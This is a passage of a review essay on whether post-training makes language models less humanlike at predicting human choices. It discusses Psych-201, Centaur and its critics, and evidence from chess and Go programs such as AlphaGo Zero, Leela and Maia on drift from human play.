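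The gap (d) between the base and instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. Both versions could have improved, with the base models improving faster, so newer instruction-tuned models don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones did.

Post-training made models worse at predicting people in every domain, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts that base models capture, and that training for correct answers overwrites these shortcuts. This is plausible, but some of the loss may arise just because the models get more answers right, since a model that solves a logic problem will poorly predict a participant who gets it wrong.

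### Is it only overconfidence?

Post-trained models often spread their probability over fewer options than base models do. As in the slot machine example, this can ruin a score even if the model's most probable option stays the same. Binz and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, the share of responses in which the person chose the model's most probable option. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models were less accurate than base models. Greater confidence alone would not have changed which option was most probable, so it can't be the whole explanation.

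This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from confidence. Suppose a base model gives its favorite option a probability of 0.70 on every trial, and people choose that option 70% of the time. Its score is 0.61. After post-training, people choose the model's favorite 68% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 0.90, and the score worsens to 0.81. If the model had instead given its favorite a probability of 0.68, the score would have been 0.63. So 0.02 of the 0.20 decline would come from the model picking people's choices less often, and the rest from overconfidence. Adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy before the comparison would show how much each contributes to the real decline.

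*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides some independent evidence, using a different score. It compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated games, such as whether to accept an offer in a negotiation. The score was the correlation between a model's probabilities and people's decisions, which penalizes overconfidence much less. If a model only gave probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, replacing them with 0.01 and 0.99 would not change its correlation.

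Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. They also won about five times as often as they lost when both versions received the same plain text, so the result doesn't depend on the post-trained models' chat format. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, at least in repeated games.

### Repeated games and single decisions

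Base models had an advantage only after the first round of a game. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained models won 61 comparisons against base models and lost 32. From the second round on, they won 4 and lost 82. Negotiation and persuasion games showed the same reversal.

The post-trained models also predicted people better when there was only one round. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games, in which two players each choose between two actions, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the one-shot games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. People's choices also followed the equilibrium fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62.

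Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict how people ought to behave. This makes their predictions more accurate when people do behave that way, and less accurate when people bluff, retaliate or return favors. The pattern is good evidence that post-training didn't simply damage the models, because general damage would have made their predictions worse everywhere.

Base models may also do better in the repeated games because they are better at continuing a pattern in a text. If a buyer has refused three times, a model could predict a fourth refusal without representing the buyer's reasons. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play favors the base models. A weaker tendency to continue patterns could also explain some of the loss on Psych-201, whose transcripts likewise include each person's earlier responses.

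The two studies disagree about single decisions. Binz and colleagues found that post-training worsened predictions in every domain, including economic games and risky choices, and Psych-201 contains data from the same study of one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used. The results may differ because the studies used different scores. A post-trained model could be better at telling which games lead more people to choose a given action, which would raise its correlation, and still be too confident about each person's choice, which would worsen its negative log-likelihood. The domain averages could also hide an improvement on these particular games.

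### Telling the model who the participant is

Researchers often try to make models more humanlike through persona prompting, which gives the model a description of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by preceding each transcript with an interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available.

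The descriptions barely changed the predictions, with effects ranging from a loss of d = 0.02 to a gain of d = 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. The effect was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior.

One reason may be that the transcript already shows how the participant behaves. Knowing that someone is 35 probably adds little to a record of 50 choices between slot machines. Personas might help more at the start of a session, or when there is no record of earlier choices. Other studies have found that personas can bring a simulated group's average answer closer to the real group's. The Psych-201 result is still strong evidence that a personal description doesn't restore the accuracy lost in post-training. It also agrees with the results from the potion game and the multiple-solution puzzles, where asking models to act as participants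 made little difference.

### Earlier findings in both directions

Evidence that human biases disappear with training goes back to 2023. Binz and colleagues cite a study from that year by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, which found that humanlike intuitive errors had emerged in language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. In a well-known example of such an error, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

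Not every bias disappeared, and Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning introduced biases that the base models didn't have. All of these models are now old, so the results are best read as history, but they show that the answer can depend on which bias is tested. A model may stop making one human error and start making another, and an average over many experiments would hide this.

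*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared OpenAI's original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The tasks covered subject-verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained on human feedback gave the most humanlike answers and made more humanlike errors, and its uncertainty closely followed how much people disagreed with one another.

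The GPT-3 result conflicts with the large loss that Binz and colleagues found in psycholinguistics, but the difference in models may matter. The gap in Qwen2 was close to zero, so earlier post-training may have done little harm. Post-training may also have improved GPT-3's performance by helping it understand what the tasks required, and newer base models may no longer need that help. The GPT-3 result comes from one model family and three tasks, so it is much weaker evidence about post-training in general than Psych-201 is. It is still a counterexample to the idea that human feedback must make a model less humanlike.

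### Centaur: training on human choices

The post-training in all these studies aimed to produce a useful assistant. In 2025, Binz and colleagues instead trained a model, Centaur, to predict what people do. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. They trained the model to predict the next token, as usual, but only the participants' responses counted toward the loss. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total.

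They then tested Centaur on new participants and on three kinds of new experiment. The table shows negative log-likelihoods for Centaur, for Llama without the extra training and for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
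| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the game with a new story, magic carpets replaced the spaceships that normally carry the player to planets in search of treasure. Psych-101 had experiments with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It included experiments on reasoning about causes and probabilities, but none on logical reasoning. The logic questions came from the LSAT, a law school admission test whose questions normally have five options. Centaur improved on Llama, but its fit may still have been poor, since giving each of five options the same probability would score 1.61.

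Centaur's training also improved predictions of people's response times and of their brain activity while they played the treasure game. The brain result is unusual because it comes from people making decisions rather than reading or listening.

When Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks it hadn't been trained on, it predicted people better than its base model did, by an average of d = 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even so, this is good evidence that post-training doesn't have to make a model less humanlike, and that the effect depends on what the model is rewarded for or trained to imitate.

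### Does Centaur model cognition?

The 2025 paper called Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition". Critics accept that it predicts choices well but dispute that description.

The first problem is that a model can predict a person's next choice without being able to behave like that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the two rates swap after 50 trials. Suppose a participant chooses the first machine for the first 53 trials and the second for the other 47. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it never switches when it plays the game itself.

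Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game using its own choices and the results of those choices. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when playing alone it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model rather than from people, which weakens the test.

Their second task used data from people, who explore unfamiliar slot machines more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a psychologists' model did, but when it played the task itself, it didn't explore more with six choices left. In the Centaur paper, Binz and colleagues had reported that its play in the same task was humanlike, because it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with people's 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Both results can be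 right, because a player can earn as much as people overall without exploring more when it has more choices left.

In a third task, players had to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when the rule changed. Centaur, which wasn't trained on this task, made many more errors than people, both by keeping to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. Three tasks are too few to show how often Centaur fails in this way, but they show that a good negative log-likelihood doesn't guarantee humanlike behavior.

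Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to understand an experiment to predict its participants. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and made three altered versions of the transcripts. One had no instructions, one replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, and one kept only the keys the participant had pressed.

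Centaur did best when it had the original text. It still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The first two versions are weak evidence for this. A transcript without instructions still describes each trial. In one task, for example, it includes how leafy a tree was, whether the participant planted it and how many points that earned, so a careful human reader could work out much of the task. The instruction to output J is also a strange test of a model trained to predict people. If the transcript shows a participant pressing other keys, the best prediction is that they will keep pressing them, whatever the instructions were.

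The version with only key presses is much stronger evidence. It contains no information about the task, so Centaur's success there must come from patterns in the responses. That success also suggests that beating the psychologists' models is easier than it sounds. Those models used one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each person from their earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues point out that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately. An outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the broader program.

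Other critics argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as moving towards a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The paper also argues that the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns. In one test in the Centaur paper, participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial player. Centaur was right about the people 64% of the time but about the artificial player only 35% of the time. This shows only what Centaur learned from human data, so it doesn't refute the critics' point that the same training on the artificial player's moves might have produced an equally good model of that player.

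*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related argument that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could behave the same way. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks basic human limits, and so behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. For example, a person with ordinary short-term memory could not recall thousands of earlier trials word for word, but nothing in Centaur's training prevents it from using them all.

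These objections are serious for the claim about cognition but matter much less for using Centaur as a tool. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) recommends models of this kind for simulating participants and reports that the data they generate are often hard to tell from human data. Namazova and colleagues' results suggest checking this similarity for each task before relying on it.

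Binz and colleagues also accept that Centaur is not yet a theory. In the 2025 paper, they used it to help find a theory for an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. They started with a rule generated by DeepSeek-R1, which was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A revised rule that weighed both considerations together fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. This simple rule provided the explanation, while Centaur was used to show how much of the behavior a better rule could predict.

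### When the reward is human behavior

Centaur learned by imitation, but a model can also learn to predict people through reinforcement learning. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this with choices between gambles in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B offers a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% of people chose B.

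The researchers started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. For each problem, the model wrote 12 reasoning traces, each ending in a prediction of how many people would choose each option. The main part of the reward was

1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|.

A prediction of 60% for the problem above would earn 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. This reward depended on how many people chose a gamble, not on which gamble was better. Traces also earned a smaller reward for using the right format. Training then made traces that scored above their group's average more likely, as in DeepSeek-R1's training.

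On 1,462 new problems, the reward-trained model had a mean squared error of 0.0148, a typical miss of about 12 percentage points. Two versions trained by imitation, one of them using Centaur's method, had errors of 0.0144 and 0.0155. The differences were not significant, so the reward-trained model predicted people about as well as the imitation-trained ones on this task. This suggests that reward training doesn't necessarily make a model less humanlike, and supports the view that the content of the reward matters most.

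The reasoning traces also changed with the training data. After training on human choices, they were mostly about the average payout of each gamble and people's dislike of risk. Zhu and colleagues then replaced the human data with the choices of an imaginary player who always takes the gamble with the higher average payout. The traces then focused on calculating and comparing those payouts. They still sometimes included dislike of risk, possibly because the prompt still described the task as predicting people.

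How well the method worked depended on the starting model. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, reward training predicted people significantly worse than imitation did, and the model did not calculate the average payouts in its traces. Zhu and colleagues think that reward training mostly brings out theories the model already contains and is unlikely to discover a new one. This matches the selection view, except that training selects among theories of human behavior instead of characters.

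Training can also make a model better at predicting a group's choices without making it reason as people do, because the reward compares only the final prediction with human data. The reasoning traces calculate payouts, consider known biases and estimate what share of people will choose each option, much as a psychologist might, while a participant deciding between $27 and a gamble may do none of this.

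## What happened to humanlike play as chess and Go programs trained?

Games offer an even larger record of human decisions than Psych-201 does. Lichess, a free chess website, holds more than a billion games and records every position, the move, the time it took and both players' ratings. Chess and Go programs have also learned by playing themselves, going from random moves to superhuman strength, and some developers kept the checkpoints. Facebook released 1,500 intermediate versions of one Go program and the 20 million games used to train them (*FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights*, 2019).

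Strength is easier to measure in games than in most subjects, because programs can play one another. The Elo system turns the results into ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time.

Even so, the ratings of successive checkpoints can mislead. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of Facebook's Go program, which reproduced earlier work by DeepMind. When the researchers rated each version against the one before it, the ratings rose fairly steadily, but a tournament among all the versions showed that skill had declined partway through training.

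### Learning by self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from its rules alone, without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with four steps:

1. A network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates who will win.
2. A tree search explores possible continuations. It spends more time on moves that have a high p or that have led to good positions so far. After 1,600 simulations, the moves it visited most get the highest search probabilities, π.
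3. The program picks a move using π, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The first term is small when the network predicted the winner, and the second is small when the moves it favors before searching match the moves the search favors. The network therefore learns to find without searching the moves that previously took a search, and the next search starts from better guesses. The formula includes no human moves, so it neither rewards nor penalizes resemblance to people.

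### Predicting professional moves

After each round of self-play, Silver and colleagues tested the network without search on positions from professional games. They measured move-matching accuracy, or how often its most probable move was the professional's. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in amateur games. The table shows results at the end of training, including those for a larger network that trained for longer:

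| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network matched professionals more often, but the self-play program was already beating it within a day of training.

A Go board has 361 points, so a network with random weights would match professionals on well under 1% of moves. Measured by how often its moves matched theirs, AlphaGo Zero became far more humanlike during self-play, although nothing in its training encouraged this. Much of the rise must come from competence, because professionals usually play good moves and a program that learns to find good moves will often find the same ones.

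The remaining gap is weak evidence for Silver and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play", though they may be right. The human-trained network matched 60.4% of moves in unseen amateur games, about 6 points more than in professional games. That difference between groups of people is larger than the difference of about 5 points between training methods. Silver and colleagues also didn't measure how often two professionals would choose the same move, so there is no noise ceiling for the 49%.

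The last column of the table gives each network's error in predicting the winners of professional games. A network that rated every position as even would have an error of 0.25. By the end of training, the self-play network predicted the winners better than the human-trained network did, although it predicted the moves less well. Evidently, a program can get better at predicting who will win people's games without getting better at predicting their moves. The paper's main text states the opposite about the winners, but the figures here come from its table of results.

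### A plateau in a second program

Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison while they trained ELF OpenGo, using 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. The match with professionals reached about 46% by step 125,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 1.5 million. The program kept getting stronger for much of that time, and became as strong as an earlier superhuman version only after about a million steps.

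The match score barely changed over more than nine tenths of the training, which doesn't fit either of the simple expectations about reward training very well. The score should have fallen if strong pressure to win pushed a program steadily away from human methods, and it should have kept rising if becoming stronger meant becoming more like professionals.

The average can stay the same, however, while the set of matching positions changes. Two checkpoints could each match professionals on 46 of 100 positions without having any of those positions in common. The average also combines different parts of the game. In ELF OpenGo, the match rose more slowly on the first 60 moves than on later moves, and the final levels differed too. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference in final levels to the opening having more reasonable choices than the endgame. To find out whether the program replaced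 humanlike moves with its own, researchers would have to compare checkpoints position by position, which the released versions make possible.

### Corner sequences and ladders

AlphaGo Zero dropped some human moves. Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. Silver and colleagues recorded when each of five joseki that professionals commonly play first appeared in self-play. After 10 hours of training, the program's most frequent corner sequence was a weak one. After 47 hours it was the "3-3 invasion", which professionals also play often. Later the program favored a variation that professionals hadn't known.

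The program found a human method and later replaced it with another, as the departure view predicts. But corner sequences are only part of a game, so a program could replace several of them without much changing how closely its overall play matches people's.

The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned was humanlike in some ways. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much like a beginner. By 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory, as more experienced players do. But it learned ladders only late in training. In a ladder, one player chases another's stones diagonally across the board, and each move nearly forces the next. The outcome depends on stones that may be far away. Human beginners learn ladders early because they can follow the line by eye to see where it ends.

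Tian and colleagues built 100 ladder positions to see whether ELF OpenGo had the same difficulty. Its performance on them rose and fell throughout training, and it still made mistakes at the end. Quadrupling the search reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them. Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorizes particular cases instead of learning the general rule because its design is poorly suited to ladders.

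Move-matching accuracy can miss differences between programs and people, such as how well they handle ladders. Few positions in a typical professional game depend on a ladder, so a program could play all of them badly and lose little accuracy. A difficulty measure would reveal the problem at once, because these positions are easy for people and hard for the program.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

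DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess by the same method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) compares its games with the 12 most popular human openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero found all 12 on its own and played each frequently at some stage of training.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network for concepts that chess players use. These included material (the total value of each side's pieces), king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. Chess engines already contain formulas for many such concepts, so the researchers could calculate the right value for any position. They then tested whether a linear probe could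 recover that value from the network's activations. A probe of this kind finds weights w and a constant b that minimize

Σ (c − w·x − b)² + λ Σ |w|,

where c is the value of the concept in a position and x is the list of activations. The penalty λ forces most weights to zero, so the probe has to find the concept in a small number of activations. A probe that can use everything might work out the concept for itself.

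McGrath and colleagues fitted probes for each concept at every layer and many checkpoints. They could recover many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the raw board position, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time, early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run developed in nearly the same way.

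This is strong evidence that human ideas about chess can arise without human data, but weaker evidence that the network thinks about chess as people do. The probes didn't recover the concepts perfectly, and McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe shows only a correlation. A network could contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move. Some of the concepts are also hard to avoid, since any strong player, human or not, has to keep track of which side has more pieces.

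The researchers also compared how AlphaZero's preferred opening moves changed over training with how those of top human players changed over history. They found striking similarities, but AlphaZero's preferences didn't develop in the same order. Good players probably come to favor certain openings because of the game itself, but they can discover them in different orders.

### The same concepts, different moves

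A network can contain human concepts and still play different moves from humans, partly because a player also has to weigh the concepts against each other. Suppose a move wins a pawn, worth +1 for material, but exposes the king, worth −2 for king safety. The alternative is a quiet move that changes neither and so scores 0. A player who multiplies king safety by 0.3 scores the capture at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and plays it, while a player who multiplies it by 0.8 scores the capture at 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and plays the quiet move. A probe could find both concepts equally well in both players.

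AlphaZero's weights did change in this way. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value v from the concepts at each checkpoint. Early in training, v depended mainly on material, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. Two checkpoints might therefore contain the same concepts and still choose different moves, and a study that used only probes would detect no drift between them.

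Many positions also have several moves of nearly equal quality, so a tiny difference in weights can change which move the program ranks first. It can likewise change which valid cell a solver picks in a puzzle with several solutions.

### Matching players at different levels

Professional Go players are a narrow group. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared chess programs with ordinary players on Lichess in nine separate rating bands from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating was 1525. Each band had about 500,000 test positions. The researchers left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left.

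One of the programs was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. They tested versions saved at different points in its training, so the results form a rough training curve. The names of the versions come from Leela's own rating scale, which isn't comparable to Lichess ratings:

| Leela version | Highest match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
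| 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

As in Go, the match with people rose as self-play continued, but unlike in ELF OpenGo, it was still rising at the strongest version tested. The two results are hard to compare directly because they involve different games and very different groups of people. The last column is more informative and shows that early checkpoints matched weak players slightly better than strong ones, while the strongest checkpoint did the reverse. But these differences were small. Version 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it didn't play like any of them in particular.

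McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks based on Leela's design on human games. They made nine versions of this model, called Maia, each trained on 12 million games from a different rating band. Maia's best scores ranged from 50.8% to 52.9%, and every version scored higher than every Leela version in all nine bands. Each version did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Similar networks can thus end up more or less humanlike depending on whether they learn from human games or learn to win. Centaur likewise predicted people better than other models did after it was trained on people's choices.

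### Weaker play isn't more humanlike

Chess websites often make a program easier to beat by limiting how far ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this limit made Stockfish, a leading engine that relied on fast search and hand-written rules for judging positions, less likely to choose the moves people played. It matched at most 41.1% of human moves at a search depth of 15, and only 35.4% at a depth of 5. Every version they tested matched strong players better than weak ones, and full-strength Stockfish predicted a weak player's moves better than a version that played at that player's level.

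Stopping Leela's training early had the same problem. Its early versions lost games like beginners, but they didn't play the moves beginners play. Maia was almost always better than Leela at predicting human moves, from the best moves to blunders. A checkpoint can therefore match a group of people in strength but make quite different mistakes.

Adding even a small tree search to Maia lowered the rate at which it matched human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with playing the network's immediate guess. Human players look ahead too, but they presumably consider different lines, and fewer of them.

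*Matilda* (2026) uses search more cautiously. It keeps a human-imitation network fixed, searches over that network's candidate moves and trains a second network to re-rank them using the search results. It reports an improvement in both chess and Go, so search can help predict people's moves if the model learns how much weight to give it. The study also notes that Maia-3, a later model in the Maia series, takes a player's rating into account only up to about 2600, so it can't use ratings to distinguish between players above that level.

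### First choices and probabilities

Most of these studies score only a model's first choice, which leaves out a lot. Suppose many people of the same rating reach the same position, and 40% play move A, 35% play B and 25% play C. Three models give the moves these probabilities:

| Model | A | B | C | Move-matching accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 40% | 1.08 |
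| Overconfident | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | 2.77 |
| Slightly shifted | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 35% | 1.08 |

As in the psychology experiments, overconfidence greatly worsens the negative log-likelihood without changing the accuracy. The slightly shifted model loses five points of accuracy, though its fit to the players barely changes. A five-point gap between two networks, like the one in the AlphaGo Zero study, could therefore come from many tiny changes or a few large ones.

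A model has to name a single move, so it can match at most 40% of the moves in this position. Limits like this probably explain why even Maia stayed near 53%. They may also explain why Leela looked closer to people when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared it with Maia directly. The strongest Leela version chose the same move as the Maia trained on 1900-rated players in 63% of positions, but matched actual players at most 46% of the time. Maia's first choice is its estimate of the most popular human move, so it leaves out the variation between individuals. Leela had never seen a human game, yet it agreed with Maia more often than with the strongest version of Stockfish, another very strong engine, which it matched in only 47% of positions. Maia's design came from Leela's, which may account for part of the agreement between them.

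### From human games to reward

AlphaGo Zero and Leela started from random weights, while language models start by learning from human text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) used chess to reproduce the stages of language model training. The Qwen model that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained on chess had already been trained on a large amount of general text. Shen and colleagues trained their models only on chess moves, so the models' starting behavior came entirely from human games.

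They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters in three stages:

1. **Pretraining:** the models learned to predict the next move in games that people had played on Lichess in 2022.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning:** the models learned to write out several possible continuations of a puzzle before choosing a move. The continuations came from a pretrained model, so they stayed close to human play.
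3. **Reinforcement learning:** the models solved puzzles that had one best move at each step. They earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

Models that predicted human games better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between prediction error on human games and later success was between −0.93 and −0.99. Being able to predict human play evidently helped the models learn to play better.

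The researchers then examined how reinforcement learning changed the probability of each legal move. The simplest possibility is sharpening, which raises every probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Sharpening keeps the moves in the same order, so move-matching accuracy doesn't change. It also makes an unlikely move even less likely relative to the favorite, even when the unlikely move is correct. If the favorite has a probability of 0.60 and the correct move has 0.02, squaring changes the ratio between them from 30:1 to 900:1.

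Sharpening described the average change but fitted individual positions only moderately well. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On some hard puzzles, it raised a correct move that had a probability below 0.05 into the top three, and on others it strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored. The answer to the wider dispute over whether reward only reweights existing behavior may therefore differ between easy and hard problems.

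In their written continuations, the models also considered more alternatives at each step and proposed better moves for both sides. But they didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled to find lines longer than five moves.

Shen and colleagues didn't set out to measure human-likeness, and their results don't show whether it fell. A correct move with a probability below 0.05 is probably one that few players in the pretraining games would choose. Making it the model's first choice would move the model away from the average player, but possibly towards a master who would find the move. The effect of raising the probability of a wrong first choice is also ambiguous. If many people make that mistake, the model's first choice still matches theirs, but the model may now give it a probability far higher than the share of people who make it.

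The puzzles are also an unusual sample, because each has a single best move. A model could change greatly on such positions and hardly at all on the quiet ones that make up most of a game. Before reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues measured how well their models predicted held-out human games. Repeating that measurement afterward, separately for players of different ratings, would show whether the models had drifted from human play. The team has released its models and data, so other researchers could do this.

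### Players who learn from programs

The people in these comparisons change too. Facebook released a version of ELF OpenGo that players could use for training, and Facebook AI (2019) quoted a claim that nearly all competitive professionals in Korea were studying with it. The claim is a testimonial on the developer's website and doesn't measure how anyone's play changed. Still, professionals who study with a superhuman program probably copy some of its play.

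A small change in fashion among professionals could change the score a lot. Suppose a network's first choice is a new corner move in 10% of test positions. If professionals chose that move in 5% of those positions before they had strong programs and in 60% afterward, the same network would match their moves 5.5 percentage points more often without any change to the network. That is about the size of the gap between AlphaGo Zero's self-play and human-trained networks.

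The professional games that Tian and colleagues used were all played before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so the plateau they found can't reflect players copying such programs. Copying is harder to rule out in chess, because strong engines have been available for much longer. Lichess lets players analyze their own games with Stockfish, and about 10% of the site's games include such an analysis. Some of the human moves used to train Maia and the models from Shen and colleagues may therefore be moves that people first learned from an engine.

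*Matilda* trains on professional Go games from 2014–15 and 2025. Testing one saved set of checkpoints against games from both periods would show how much human play had changed. Studies of drift should also report the dates of the human games they use.

### How far the comparison reaches

Self-play networks for Go and chess start with random moves, so almost anything they learn brings them closer to competent people. Language models have already learned a great deal from human text when reward training begins, so they start out much more humanlike and could become less so. The rising curves in Go and chess therefore don't imply that reward training will make language models more humanlike.

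AlphaGo Master is a closer parallel. It used the same training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then later lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master may have lost because of habits learned from human games or because of its hand-designed features, which Zero didn't have. Silver and colleagues' table of move predictions leaves Master out, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made Master less humanlike than its starting point.

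A position in a game also has fewer good moves than many other tasks have good answers. When one move is much better than the rest, people and programs tend to agree on it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that both Maia and Leela matched people more often as the gap between the best and second-best moves grew. An essay or a piece of advice rarely has one best version, so competence alone will do less to make a model's answer match a person's. Short mathematics answers are more like chess moves in this respect, although people and models can reach the same answer in different ways.

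The findings about measurement carry over more easily to language models. Weakening Stockfish didn't make it play like a weak person, so an early or low-accuracy checkpoint of a language model isn't necessarily a good model of a novice. Maia matched fewer human moves when it used search, so a language model's resemblance to people may also depend on whether it answers immediately or after a long reasoning trace. Probes found human concepts in AlphaZero even though some of its choices differed from people's, so finding a human concept in a language model wouldn't show that the model uses it as a person would.

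## What else changes between two checkpoints?

Adding search made Maia look less humanlike even though its network stayed the same. Comparing two language model checkpoints can mislead in a similar way, because post-training changes how often a model is right, how confident it is, which prompt format suits it and whether it reasons before answering. Each of these can change a human-likeness score by itself.

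### Accuracy

Rising accuracy looks like drift away from people on problems they often fail, and like growing human-likeness on problems they usually solve. Suppose 60% of people solve a logic problem. If an early checkpoint gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and a later one gives it 0.95, the negative log-likelihood on people's answers worsens from 0.67 to 1.23. On a problem that 95% of people solve, the same change would improve it from 0.53 to 0.20. Rising accuracy also lowers the largest possible error consistency once the model is more accurate than people.

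One control is to compare the checkpoints only on problems that both solve about equally often. Researchers could sample 100 answers to each problem from each checkpoint and keep the problems where the success rates differ by less than five percentage points. They should use half the answers to choose the problems and the other half to calculate the scores. Otherwise they will keep some problems where the two rates looked similar only by luck.

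The matched problems are an unusual sample because training made little difference to success on them. Drift on these problems is good evidence that something other than accuracy changed. A lack of drift is weaker evidence that the model's methods stayed the same, since they may have changed mainly on the problems it learned to solve.

### Determinism

The overconfidence that often comes with post-training makes later checkpoints look less humanlike on any measure that uses probabilities or the variety of answers.

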